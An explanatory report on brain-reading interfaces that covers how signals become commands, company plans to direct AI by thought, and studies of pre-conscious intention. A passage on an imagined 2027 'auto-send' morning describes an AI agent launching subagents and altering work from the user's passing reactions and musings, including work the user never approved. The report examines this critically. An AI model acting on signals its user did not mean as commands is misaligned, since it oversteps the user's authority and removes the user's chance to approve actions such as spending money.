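# Brain-reading input interfaces and the risk that an AI acts on desires its user did not mean as commands

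## What does a brain-reading interface measure, and how does the signal become a command?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and uses it to control a computer or machine, for example to move a cursor, type a sentence or close a robotic hand. Researchers first built BCIs for people with severe paralysis, whose brains still produce signals for speech or movement that no longer reach their muscles. Several companies now want to connect BCIs to AI systems that carry out requests, so that a person could direct an AI by thought. The risk is that the AI acts on something the person never meant as a request, such as a passing thought or a wish they would disown. The size of that risk depends first on what the sensors can detect and on the rule the software uses to separate commands from other brain activity.

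### What the sensors pick up

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode within a fraction of a millimetre of a neuron can record that cell's individual spikes. A sensor farther away records only the combined activity of many cells. Other methods track blood flow, which increases where neurons are active but lags behind their activity. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods in *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. The figures below come from that paper, except those for ultrasound, which come from the review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*.

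| Method | Where the sensors sit | What they pick up | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectrode array | In the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Spikes of single neurons, and local group activity | 0.01–0.1 mm | Under 1 ms |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | On the brain's surface, or on the membrane over it | Group activity | Millimetres | Milliseconds |
| Blood-vessel electrodes | In a vein next to the cortex | Group activity | Millimetres | Milliseconds |
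| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Electrical activity through bone and skin | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | In a helmet around the head | Magnetic fields | Millimetres to centimetres | Milliseconds |
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | In a scanner | Oxygen in the blood | Millimetres | Seconds |
| Functional ultrasound | Over a window in the skull | Blood flow | About 0.1 mm | About 0.4 s |

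Microelectrode arrays give the most detailed signal, but implanting them requires opening the skull, and scar tissue can weaken the recording over the years. Blood-vessel electrodes avoid that operation. The best-known device of this kind, Synchron's Stentrode, is a mesh tube with sixteen electrodes. Doctors thread it through the jugular vein into a large vein along the top of the brain, beside the areas that control movement. Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, a team that includes Synchron staff, followed five users for six to twelve months and found that the signal stayed largely stable (*Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, 2025). The signal is probably less rich than what an array in the cortex records.

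Methods that leave the skull closed lose detail. In EEG, bone and scalp weaken the fast components of the signal, and the electrodes also pick up movements of the eyes and face. MEG avoids most of the distortion from the skull, but the scanner is expensive and needs a shielded room. fMRI is too slow to isolate single words because every word a person hears within several seconds affects the same image, as *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* points out. Ultrasound is faster and more detailed than fMRI, but *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* notes that a good signal still requires a surgical opening in the skull or an implant that lets sound through. It has barely been used in human BCIs.

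### From electrode to action

A man with the paralysing disease ALS used a speech implant at home for nearly two years. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage from signal to command. When the man tries to speak, 256 electrodes in the speech area of his motor cortex pick up the voltage around them, which the equipment samples 30,000 times a second. Software then computes two features for each electrode, a count of spikes and the power of the signal, which makes 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. It counts a spike each time the voltage crosses −4.5 times that electrode's root mean square, a measure of how much the voltage normally fluctuates.

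These numbers go to the decoder, the trained model that maps recorded brain activity to words, movements or choices. Here the decoder is a neural network that outputs a probability every 80 milliseconds for each of the 39 speech sounds of American English and for silence. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the sounds and are likely in English. Once the man stops speaking, a large language model rescores the candidate sentences. The language models add a prior, an expectation about what the user will say that exists before any brain signal arrives. The sentence appears on a screen. The man can correct it, have a synthetic voice read it out, or send it to the active text field on his computer, where it has the same effect as typing.

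Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues (2012), in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing*, call this kind of mapping direct, because trying to say a word produces that word. In an indirect mapping, the mental act has no natural connection to the result. To send a robotic arm to the right, for example, a user might imagine moving a leg. Stentrode users also use an indirect mapping. They try to press down with their ankles, as if on a car's accelerator, or to make a fist, and the computer registers a click.

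### The threshold that makes a command

A command is a signal the user produces in order to make the system do something. A decoder that runs continuously also produces probabilities while the user is resting or thinking about something else. The software has no access to the user's purpose, so the designers have to set a probability cut-off above which it treats a signal as a command.

The home-use implant has a simple rule of this kind. Besides speech, it decodes mouse clicks, which the man at first produced by trying to squeeze his right fist, though he later reported a more intuitive strategy. Every 10 milliseconds, the click decoder compares the probability of "click" with that of "no click". The computer clicks only if "click" is more probable in at least a proportion *T* of the 10-millisecond bins in a 70-millisecond window. If *T* is 0.7, for instance, "click" must be more probable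 in at least five of the seven bins. The man can adjust the sensitivity, 1 − *T*, on the screen. Raising it makes clicking easier but also makes false activations more likely, where the system acts although the user gave no command. Lowering it means that some real attempts fail.

The Stentrode's software applies several thresholds in sequence. Signal power in chosen frequency bands must stay above a threshold for a minimum time to count as a burst, and the number of bursts and their rate of change must pass a further threshold before the computer registers a click. Engineers tune the burst thresholds to each person and gesture. The software also blocks the click if the signal is very strong, because such a signal probably comes from interference. Users adapt too. One participant's movement signal weakened over the months, and the measured gap between his resting activity and his commands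 shrank, but his accuracy held up. Chetty and colleagues think he had learned how little effort a click required.

### Command, intention and desire

A cut-off sorts brain activity by strength and pattern, which need not match the difference between what a person wants and what they mean to do. Suppose Ruth is finishing work late, wearing a BCI connected to an assistant that can order food. She feels like a pizza. This is a desire, a pull towards an outcome that she may have without planning to act on it. If she decides to order one as soon as the work is done, she has an intention, a settled plan. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose account Thinnes-Elker and colleagues adopt, calls intentions "conduct-controlling" and desires "merely potential influencers of action". Ruth gives a command only when she produces a signal in order to make the assistant order, for example by attempting to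 say "one margherita, please".

A subconscious desire influences a person without their being aware of it. Ruth might have one if she keeps returning to a page of restaurant photographs but honestly denies being hungry. A disowned desire is one the person knows about but does not want to be moved by, such as Ruth's craving to eat late at night after she has resolved to stop. A preconscious signal is brain activity that predicts a choice, a movement or a noticed error before the person reports being aware of it. In Ruth's case, it might be activity in her motor cortex shortly before she realises that she is about to select "order".

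These states don't occupy clearly separate places in the brain. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues pooled 22 brain-imaging studies of intention, which together reported 303 peaks of activity. Only two clusters appeared reliably, both in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. One explanation the researchers offer is that neuroscientists had studied several kinds of intention under a single name. A decoder learns the distinctions in its training data. For a movement BCI, these are typically between attempting a movement and resting, or between one movement and another, so nothing in the data would teach the decoder to separate Ruth's plan from her craving.

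### Input the user did not produce on purpose

A BCI can also use brain activity that the user did not produce as a command. This activity is called implicit input, and engineers call a device that relies on it a passive BCI. Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues (2020), in *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, tested one on 24 aircrew, most of them military pilots. The participants first wore EEG caps while they listened to series of tones and counted the rare target tones, which gave the researchers samples of each person's brain response to relevant and irrelevant sounds. The participants then flew a simulated business jet while alerts and air traffic control messages came in, and software used the EEG to estimate whether each pilot had processed an alert as relevant. A computer model of the pilot that used these estimates matched the pilots' responses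 with 87% accuracy, compared with 72% for a model without them.

The pilots were not trying to communicate any of this. Klaproth and colleagues put the typical accuracy of such classifiers at 65 to 95% for single events, which may be good enough if the worst outcome is an unnecessary reminder about a fuel pump. That accuracy would be harder to accept if an error could make a purchase or send a message. A headset registers involuntary reactions as well as deliberate attempts, so the software's designers decide whether to use deliberate or implicit input.

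### How well decoding works in late 2026

Implants give the best results. When the man in the home-use study read sentences aloud from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. It was less accurate in his own conversations, where he rated 53% of sentences as fully correct at once, corrected another 13%, and called 26% mostly correct. This is partly because he often ran several sentences together, so one wrong word kept a long utterance from being rated fully correct. The errors can also be fluent, as in the "mostly correct" sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales".

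Implants can also let people type. Justin Jude and colleagues used one to decode the finger movements that two paralysed people attempted on an imaginary keyboard (Nature Asia's *Neuroscience*, 2026). One of them reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and the device needed as few as 30 practice sentences. These systems decode attempts to move muscles, including those used for speech. Inner speech, the words a person says only in the mind, is harder to decode, though a Stanford team has decoded some of it.

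The most prominent results without surgery are those of Brain2Qwerty, a system from Meta that reconstructs what people type from MEG or EEG. In the study of the first version, published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, 35 healthy volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised. With MEG, the system got 29% of characters wrong on average, and 18% for the best participants (张, 2026, *脑机接口技术借AI实现脑活动转文字*). With EEG, which is cheaper and more portable, the error was 65%. According to the preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), the MEG recording has to be aligned with the keystrokes, so the software already has the timing of each key press when it predicts the letter.

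Meta released a second version in June 2026. Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded the brain activity of nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences, and fine-tuned large language models to help reconstruct the text (*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, 2026). On average, 39% of words were wrong. The first version's 29% error rate counted characters, and one wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so the higher figure does not show that accuracy fell. For the best participant, half of the sentences had at most one wrong word. Each doubling of the data improved accuracy by about the same amount. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. That is a large improvement, but the volunteers were moving their fingers on a keyboard, and The Next Web's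 *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) objects that the people this technology is for cannot type.

On 13 March 2026, China's medical regulator approved Neuracle's NEO implant. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in Class III, the category for the highest-risk medical devices, to receive market approval anywhere. Isaacs-Thomas (2026) explains in *ICYMI* that the implant is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull, with electrodes on the membrane around the brain. Its range of commands is narrow. The software recognises when a person with a spinal injury in the neck is trying to grasp or let go, and an air-driven glove moves the fingers.

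The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *全球首例获批植入式脑机接口NEO完成商业化手术，面向脊髓损伤患者* (2026) that after three months all 32 participants met the trial's criterion for grasping with the device's help. By then, 69% also scored at least six points higher on a standard hand-function test taken without the glove. Surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial implantation on 13 July. Patients have to train for six hours a day for more than a month, while doctors keep adjusting the algorithm to their signals. A review by Tu (2026) found that evidence on the long-term safety of implanted BCIs in general remains fragmented.

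All the good results come from trained tasks rather than free thought. Participants repeated sentences, typed, or tried to close a hand, and the software had learned from examples of people doing the same. The man with ALS chose his own words at home, but he still had to try to say them. An fMRI decoder that produced running text from brain scans also relied on set tasks. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, its participants listened to speech, imagined telling one of five short stories, and watched silent films in the scanner. Tests for false activation are scripted too. In the Stentrode trial, "rest" meant looking at a circle on a screen for ten seconds, so the accuracy figures cover quiet waiting but not an hour of daydreaming or an argument with a relative.

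## Who proposes to direct AI by thought, and what would the AI do?

Most proposals to direct AI by thought come from people who run or fund technology companies. They want to get a person's wishes to a computer faster than fingers or a voice can. They differ on whether the user has to intend a thought as an instruction, and some never address this.

### Musk's case for Neuralink

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants. A year later he explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban, who published them in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Musk called moving two thumbs to use a phone "crazy slow communication". He thought that a link this slow would keep AI separate from people, and that a separate and far more intelligent AI would be more likely to turn on them. He argued that with a fast enough link, the AI would feel like another layer of the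 user's own mind. Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027.

Urban asked whether everyone could then know what he was thinking. Musk said no, because "you would have to will it", just as a mouth doesn't talk unless its owner wills it to. Musk's condition is close to the definition of a command, but Urban's own picture of daily life with the device is less strict. The lights go off when a person decides at bedtime to have them off, but the coffee maker starts when the person thinks about wanting coffee. It is responding to a desire rather than a decision, and someone who wants coffee at ten at night may have already decided not to have any.

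Neuralink's implant reads something much narrower today. A surgical robot threads about 1,024 electrodes into the motor cortex, and software turns imagined hand movements into cursor movements and clicks. The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. Before the operation in January 2024, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth, as Vance recounts in a LIFE magazine profile, *The Merge*. Some of the threads pulled back after the surgery and he lost usable channels, but Neuralink restored the implant's function by adjusting its software. By late 2025 he was using it for about ten hours a day to browse, send messages and play chess, according to Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*. Apart from one recipient's use of the chatbot Grok, the AI in these systems decodes the movement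 and the user chooses what to do.

Neuralink is also testing a speech implant, in a trial called VOICE. Quintet's *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (2026) describes a video the company released in September 2026 of the third participant, an ALS patient named Terry, whose implant turns the words he thinks into speech. On 28 October the company announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that Neuralink did not describe the test task or give any long-term results. The vocabulary is the same size as in the home-use study, but the error rates are hard to compare without knowing the task.

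In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage test of whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. It is the first US pivotal trial of an implanted BCI, and it will follow people with severe paralysis from ALS for up to 24 months. More than 30 people had received implants in the earlier studies, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). Musk had expected a product for severe brain injuries in about four years, as Toh (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers*, but nine years later the implant is still not on sale.

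### From Altman's essay to Merge Labs

Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that humans and a superhuman AI would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, so it would be better for them to join. He was vague about how, suggesting that people might plug electrodes into their brains or just become close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. The essay proposes no device and doesn't discuss which thoughts an AI should act on.

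In August 2025, Altman told journalists at a dinner that he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and that he might want the device to be "read-only", meaning that it would record brain activity without stimulating the brain. He also ruled out surgery like Neuralink's. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him as saying he "would definitely not sew something to my brain". The designers of a read-only device would still have to choose which of the user's thoughts ChatGPT should respond to. A wrong choice would matter little if ChatGPT only wrote replies, since the user could ignore them, but it would matter more if ChatGPT could carry out tasks.

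In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a company that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. The round raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that people gain each time they get a more direct way to express what they intend. It adds that fast brain interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". An AI working from a limited signal has to supply part of the interpretation itself, and OpenAI did not explain how the AI would tell a settled plan from a passing wish.

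Merge Labs wants to read far more of the brain than an implant in the motor cortex can. Its founders described the plan in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The company chose ultrasound because it can reach many centimetres into the brain. It would add proteins to neurons so that their activity shows up more clearly in the signal. The first devices might sit on the membrane around the brain, and later ones outside the head.

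Little of this exists yet. The proteins would probably have to be delivered by gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge plans to start with medical trials but gave no dates for them in its launch post, where it said it would "think in decades rather than years", as TechInformed reported. In October 2026 the press still described its interface as under construction.

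### Conduit and Bridge Neurotech

Conduit, a San Francisco start-up, has the nearer goal of selling a wearable device that sends the user's thoughts to AI assistants without surgery. Rio Popper and the AI researcher Clem von Stengel founded the company in 2024, and the interview in Wait But Why had drawn one of them into the field. To train the decoder, Conduit pays people $50 to $55 to spend two hours talking or typing to a language model while wearing a four-pound helmet. Each person can take part up to 32 times and discuss anything, according to *This Startup Will Pay You $50 to Let AI Read Your Mind* (Wright, 2026).

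The helmet combines EEG with other sensors, including near-infrared sensors that track blood oxygen. Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that roughly 10,000 hours of data had been collected from thousands of people by December 2025. The model's task is to use brain activity from the seconds before a participant speaks or types to infer the meaning of what they are about to say or type.

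Conduit's main evidence so far is a trend reported in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), a blog post by Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI to join the company in July 2026. Cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the model's output matches the participant's text in meaning, rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the data, the pattern Meta found with Brain2Qwerty. Bashkansky says the field is in its "GPT-2 era", after an OpenAI language model from 2019, and expects context to make up for noise in the signal much as a map does for GPS. Cosine similarity doesn't translate into a word error rate, so the trend can't be used to estimate how often the decoder would misread a request.

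The training method uses what participants went on to say or type as its targets. Participants also have thoughts they keep to themselves while they listen, read or choose their words, but those thoughts leave no text to train on. Even with more hours of the same data, a model could learn which words someone is about to produce and still have no examples of thoughts the person would rather not send.

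Bridge Neurotech, which came out of stealth in October 2026 with $13.5 million, also wants to avoid surgery. Its founder, Will Biederman, developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants. The company plans a wearable that uses ultrasound to track the brain's blood flow through the skull, and AI models would decode the measurements. According to ICT&health's *In Entwicklung* (2026), an AI could in future derive commands from the device. Bridge is only now enrolling participants in its first human study. Healthy adults will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity, and people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain implants can also take part, according to Constantin (2026), in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*.

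The skull is the main obstacle. In June 2026, another company, Aleph, published a detailed 3D image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken with ultrasound through the intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents this as a world first. The image shows where the vessels are, but a decoder needs to follow how blood flow changes from moment to moment as the person thinks.

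### A morning with auto-send on

Bashkansky's post also gives the most detailed account of what an AI would do with decoded thoughts. She imagines a morning at Conduit's office in 2027, a scene she calls optimistic but highly plausible. In it, she puts on a headband, pairs it with her laptop and opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. She has auto-send on, a setting that sends decoded thoughts to an AI without the user reviewing them. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns her latest brain activity into text and sends it to GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. GPT-7 gives each task to a subagent, another AI process that runs in the background.

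The agent has been working on a research problem for more than a day, and she looks over its results. The table lists the events in order.

| What goes through her mind | Kind of thought | What the AI does | Does she decide on anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels on a plot confuse her | Reaction | Relabels the plot and adds a description of each line | No |
| The "AI-speak" in a paragraph annoys her | Reaction | Rewrites the paragraph | No |
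| The symbols in some equations make her curious | Reaction | Adds an explanation in cleaner notation | No |
| She wonders whether spherical harmonics, a mathematical tool, might be useful after all | Musing | Starts a subagent | No |
| She decides to make a quick slideshow of the plot for her teammates | Decision, perhaps a command | Starts a subagent | Yes |
| While making coffee, she recalls what she wants to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day | Musing | Decides that another plot needs updating before she shows it, and starts a subagent | No |

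All six thoughts set an AI to work, but only in the one about the slideshow does she make a decision. Even that thought may not be a command in the strict sense, because she decides to make the slides herself and the story doesn't say that she aims the thought at Codex. Someone used to auto-send might well mean it as a command, much as a manager says "I'll need slides for this" within earshot of an assistant. She had also chosen to leave auto-send on. That choice covers sending in general, but she made it before she had any of these thoughts.

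The first three thoughts reach GPT-7 as polite requests. The decoder turns her confusion about the plot into an instruction to relabel the legend and add a simple description of each line. Her confusion alone doesn't imply that instruction, since she might have understood the plot after another ten seconds or decided it wasn't worth fixing. Conduit's model produces the request using a prior about what she tends to say. In the coffee break example, the decoder passes on the recollection about lunch, and Codex then makes its own guess about what she might want to have ready.

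A wrong guess would do little harm in this scene. She could change the legend back, and an unwanted subagent would only waste some computing. Her wishes are also easier to predict because she is working on the project that the agent knows about. Bashkansky wrote the scene to show the device's appeal, so every guess in it is welcome. The same setting would be riskier with an assistant like Ruth's, which can spend her money. Ruth's late-night craving for a pizza is at least as clear a sign of what she wants as confusion about a legend, but she has resolved not to act on it.

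Bashkansky expects that by 2030 AI companies will do without the text and train their models to take Conduit's encoded brain activity directly, so that users can convey mental images and other thoughts that are hard to put into words. This would also remove a useful record, because in the 2027 version the user can at least scroll back and read how the decoder interpreted her request.

### The case for thought as input

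The best-supported reason to build these systems is that some people cannot speak or type. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in the home-use study, can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch. He could hardly talk without the decoder, so some errors are worth accepting for him. Sumner Norman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoring lost functions and adding new ones "live on a continuum", since the same technology can do both. That may be true of the sensors, but Harrell has to try to say a word before the system does anything, and auto-send would drop that requirement. His benefits are therefore not evidence that a system would work well if it acted on thoughts the user had not addressed to it.

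Speed is a weaker argument for people who can use a keyboard. Neuralink's 75 words a minute would greatly help someone who cannot speak, but a fast typist already manages it. A much faster device would have to pick up thoughts before the user has put them into words. Urban made this point in 2017, when he described words as compressed approximations of thoughts. Skipping words is attractive because people often know what they want before they can phrase it, but phrasing a request also gives them time to decide against it.

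The argument from effort has a similar weakness. To get a legend relabelled today, Bashkansky would have to notice the problem, decide it was worth fixing and type a request. Many small improvements never happen because typing is too much trouble. Auto-send would save her that work and let her read plots and make coffee as usual. It would also skip the step where she decides whether she wants the change, although she may be glad to skip that step for a legend.

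Bashkansky's most interesting reason is that the AI would no longer have to guess what the user wants. She imagines that by 2030, using an AI without the headband will feel like talking to a powerful alien that "isn't sure what I want" and is afraid of making her angry. People leave things out of written prompts, and even a rough signal of confusion or annoyance could help an assistant choose between two readings of a request. In her example, however, brain activity replaces the request, so the signal has to carry more information. The decoder then does some of the guessing instead of the assistant, and the user may not notice a wrong guess until the work is under way.

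Musk and Altman also see the link as protection against an AI with goals of its own, and Bashkansky likes that it keeps a "human-in-the-loop". Alex Blania, another co-founder of Merge Labs, gives a different reason, which is that people will need such devices to be more creative and understand things better once AI is very capable. Whether a faster link would give people more control depends on what it transmits. In the imagined morning, Bashkansky mainly supplies signals. She looks at the results afterwards, but she doesn't approve any task before the agents start it.

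## Can a machine act before the person knows what they intend?

Nancy Smith played the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. She joined a clinical trial at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where researchers linked an implant in her brain to an on-screen keyboard. When she imagined playing, the decoder identified which finger she imagined using and pressed the matching key, letting her play simple tunes such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Smith said that sometimes "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it". Richard Andersen, who led the trial, says in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that the system could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

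Smith also said that the decoder seemed to know the tune. It had learned only single finger movements from simple cues, so the tune presumably came from her brain. The most likely explanation is that the decoder picked up her plan for each note before she felt she was playing it.

Her keyboard used signals from the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the head that helps plan movements. *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier evidence that this area is active before movement. Electrical stimulation there can give people an urge to move. People with damage there can still start a movement, but they report feeling the urge at about the moment they moved, whereas healthy people report feeling it about 200 milliseconds before they moved. People normally do some planning without being aware of it. Someone who reaches for a cup of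 coffee doesn't notice the brain working out which arm muscles to contract.

### Libet's clock

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet raised a similar puzzle in 1983, with people who could move normally. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues describe his method in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (2023). Participants watched a dot circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, they flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of voltage that precedes voluntary movement.

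When participants said they had not planned the movement in advance, the readiness potential began on average 550 milliseconds before it. They reported becoming aware of wanting to move only 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet adjusted this to 150 milliseconds because he believed people placed events on the clock about 50 milliseconds too early. He concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, though he thought the person still had time to veto it.

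Later studies generally found the same order of events, but the reported times are less reliable than they look. A team that repeated the whole experiment in 2018 got an average time of awareness 105 milliseconds later than Libet's. In a review of almost 40 similar studies, people reported awareness earlier relative to the movement when the instructions mentioned an "urge" rather than an "intention".

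A claim that a machine acted "before the user was aware" depends heavily on how researchers measured awareness. They can ask people to read a clock, or interrupt them at unpredictable moments and work out from their responses whether they already intended to move. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* compared the two methods in twelve people. The intention began 0.15 seconds before the movement according to the clock, but 2.17 seconds before it according to the interruptions. The second figure places the intention before the readiness potential, which started about 1.5 seconds before the movement. However, *Probing for Intentions* warns that the interruptions may themselves disturb the process.

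### What the electrodes in Smith's brain picked up

Aflalo and colleagues adapted Libet's clock for Smith and a second participant with implants in the same area. The researchers cued them either to shrug a shoulder, which they could still do, or to try to squeeze a hand, which they could not. The participants waited for at least one turn of the clock and then moved, or tried to, when they felt the urge. Activity in the parietal cortex rose steeply hundreds of milliseconds before the moment they reported feeling the urge. The researchers recorded from the shoulder muscle and found early muscle activity in less than 1% of shrug trials, so the rise did not come from a movement already under way.

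The researchers traced the activity back further, to the cue that told participants which movement to make. To find out what it depended on, they ran a second experiment in which Smith could skip a trial if she decided to at least 1.5 seconds before the cue. In the trials she took part in, about 65% of 286, planning activity followed the cue. When she had decided to skip, that activity was missing or quickly died away. The signals "were not making the choice for Nancy", Aflalo says in Caltech's *New insights into the neuroscience behind conscious awareness of choice*. They were part of how her brain carried out a choice she had already made.

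That is a reasonable reading, although it rests on one person's account of when she decided. Before the cue appeared, the researchers could not detect her decision to take part. They think this part of the parietal cortex may not represent such decisions, but they acknowledge that they could not independently check when she made them.

In the third experiment, the one most like playing a tune, Smith moved her shoulder, thumb or index finger in any order she liked and tried to be unpredictable. At about the time she made one movement, the recordings already contained information about the next one. When she left longer gaps between movements, this information was present at least 1.9 seconds before the next movement. The result held after the researchers removed the activity that belonged to the current movement.

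However, they did not ask Smith when she chose each movement, because they wanted her to move freely. She was told to move as soon as she decided, but she may sometimes have already had the next movement in mind. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that early planning explains the piano result, but they did not measure when Smith felt each note begin.

### How a plan sets off the decoder

A plan in the brain does no harm unless the decoder mistakes it for a command. A simple decoder compares the current activity with patterns it has learned from rest and from movement, and picks the nearest. Aflalo and colleagues measured how close the activity came to a false match with this formula:

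(*D*<sub>rest</sub> − *D*<sub>go</sub>) / (*D*<sub>rest</sub> + *D*<sub>go</sub>)

Here *D*<sub>rest</sub> is the distance of the current activity from the resting pattern, and *D*<sub>go</sub> is its distance from the movement pattern. Both distances account for how much the activity normally varies. The result lies between −1 and 1. When it is above zero, the activity is closer to the movement pattern, so the decoder reports a movement.

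Right after the cue, the activity jumped towards the movement pattern. On average, it then settled about halfway to the boundary between rest and movement and stayed there while the participant waited. But activity varies from trial to trial, and on some trials it crossed the boundary, so the decoder reported a movement that the participant had planned but not yet started. Cleaner recordings alone would not solve this, because the decoder was responding to a real plan.

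The researchers solved most of the problem by giving the decoder more patterns, including one for planning. They also used a hidden Markov model, a method that accounts for the order in which states usually occur. On the same recordings, the decoded movements lined up much better with the moment the participants meant to move. But the model had learned the order and length of the stages in the experiment, and it worked in half-second steps. Someone using an implant at home gets no cue to mark the start of a plan, so the method may work less well there.

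### Where the electrodes sit

Most of the implants described so far record from the motor cortex or beside it. The primary motor cortex is the last part of the cortex to process a movement before the signal reaches the spinal cord, so a device recording there should have less time to act before the person knows what they intend. Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* with a paralysed 27-year-old man who had used his implant for more than five years.

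When the decoder detected that the man was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles and his real hand squeezed a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later. He used a clock like Libet's to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved, or when he had heard the tone. Because the machine connected his intention to his hand, the researchers could also close his hand on some trials when he had not intended to move, and keep it still on others when he had.

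On average, spiking in the motor cortex began to rise 14 milliseconds after the time the participant gave for his intention. The estimated uncertainty was about 120 milliseconds either way, so the two roughly coincided. In contrast, an earlier study of areas further forward in the brain, including the supplementary motor area, found that neurons changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before people felt the intention. A device that reads those areas, or the parietal cortex, has much more opportunity to act before its user feels ready.

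The choice of site does not settle whether a machine can act before the person knows what they intend, because a decoder can find patterns that an average hides. The man's decoder combined signals from 96 electrodes. Its output began to differ between trials with and without an intention 1.1 seconds before the movement, about half a second before he reported intending to move. The output was still below the threshold for closing his hand at that point, but with a low enough threshold, the same implant could have acted before he was aware of any intention.

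The comparison is less certain because the man reported his own movements as happening almost half a second earlier than they did. If his reports of intention were early by the same amount, the spiking would have started well before the intention, and the motor cortex would look more like the parietal cortex. Noel and colleagues discuss this bias and stress that they studied only one person. Their result is a good reason to prefer the motor cortex for a device that should wait for its user, but it does not guarantee that the device will wait.

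The parietal cortex has another drawback. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026) recorded from the parietal and motor cortex of paralysed participants and found that neurons in the upper parietal cortex used a shared code for actions a person intended and actions they watched someone else perform. Neurons in the motor cortex mainly represented the person's own intentions, although their combined activity still carried some information about observed actions. A parietal decoder would therefore have to distinguish what the user intends to do now from what they see others do and from what they plan to do later.

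Early timing may not be the only reason Smith felt that the keys pressed themselves. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, asked the man with the muscle stimulator whether he had caused each movement. He reliably said yes when what he saw and felt both matched the movement he had tried to make. When the researchers made only one of the two match, his answers varied. The timing of the movement within a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second helped to predict whether he would say yes. A user's feeling of control is therefore a poor test of whether a device acted too soon.

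### A decision or a random drift?

Libet took the start of the readiness potential as the start of a decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that nothing may have been decided at that point. Participants in Libet's task have agreed to move at some point but have no particular reason to move now. According to Schurger and colleagues, this agreement brings activity in the motor system close to the threshold for moving, and random fluctuations eventually carry it over. The standard form of such a model is

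Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise

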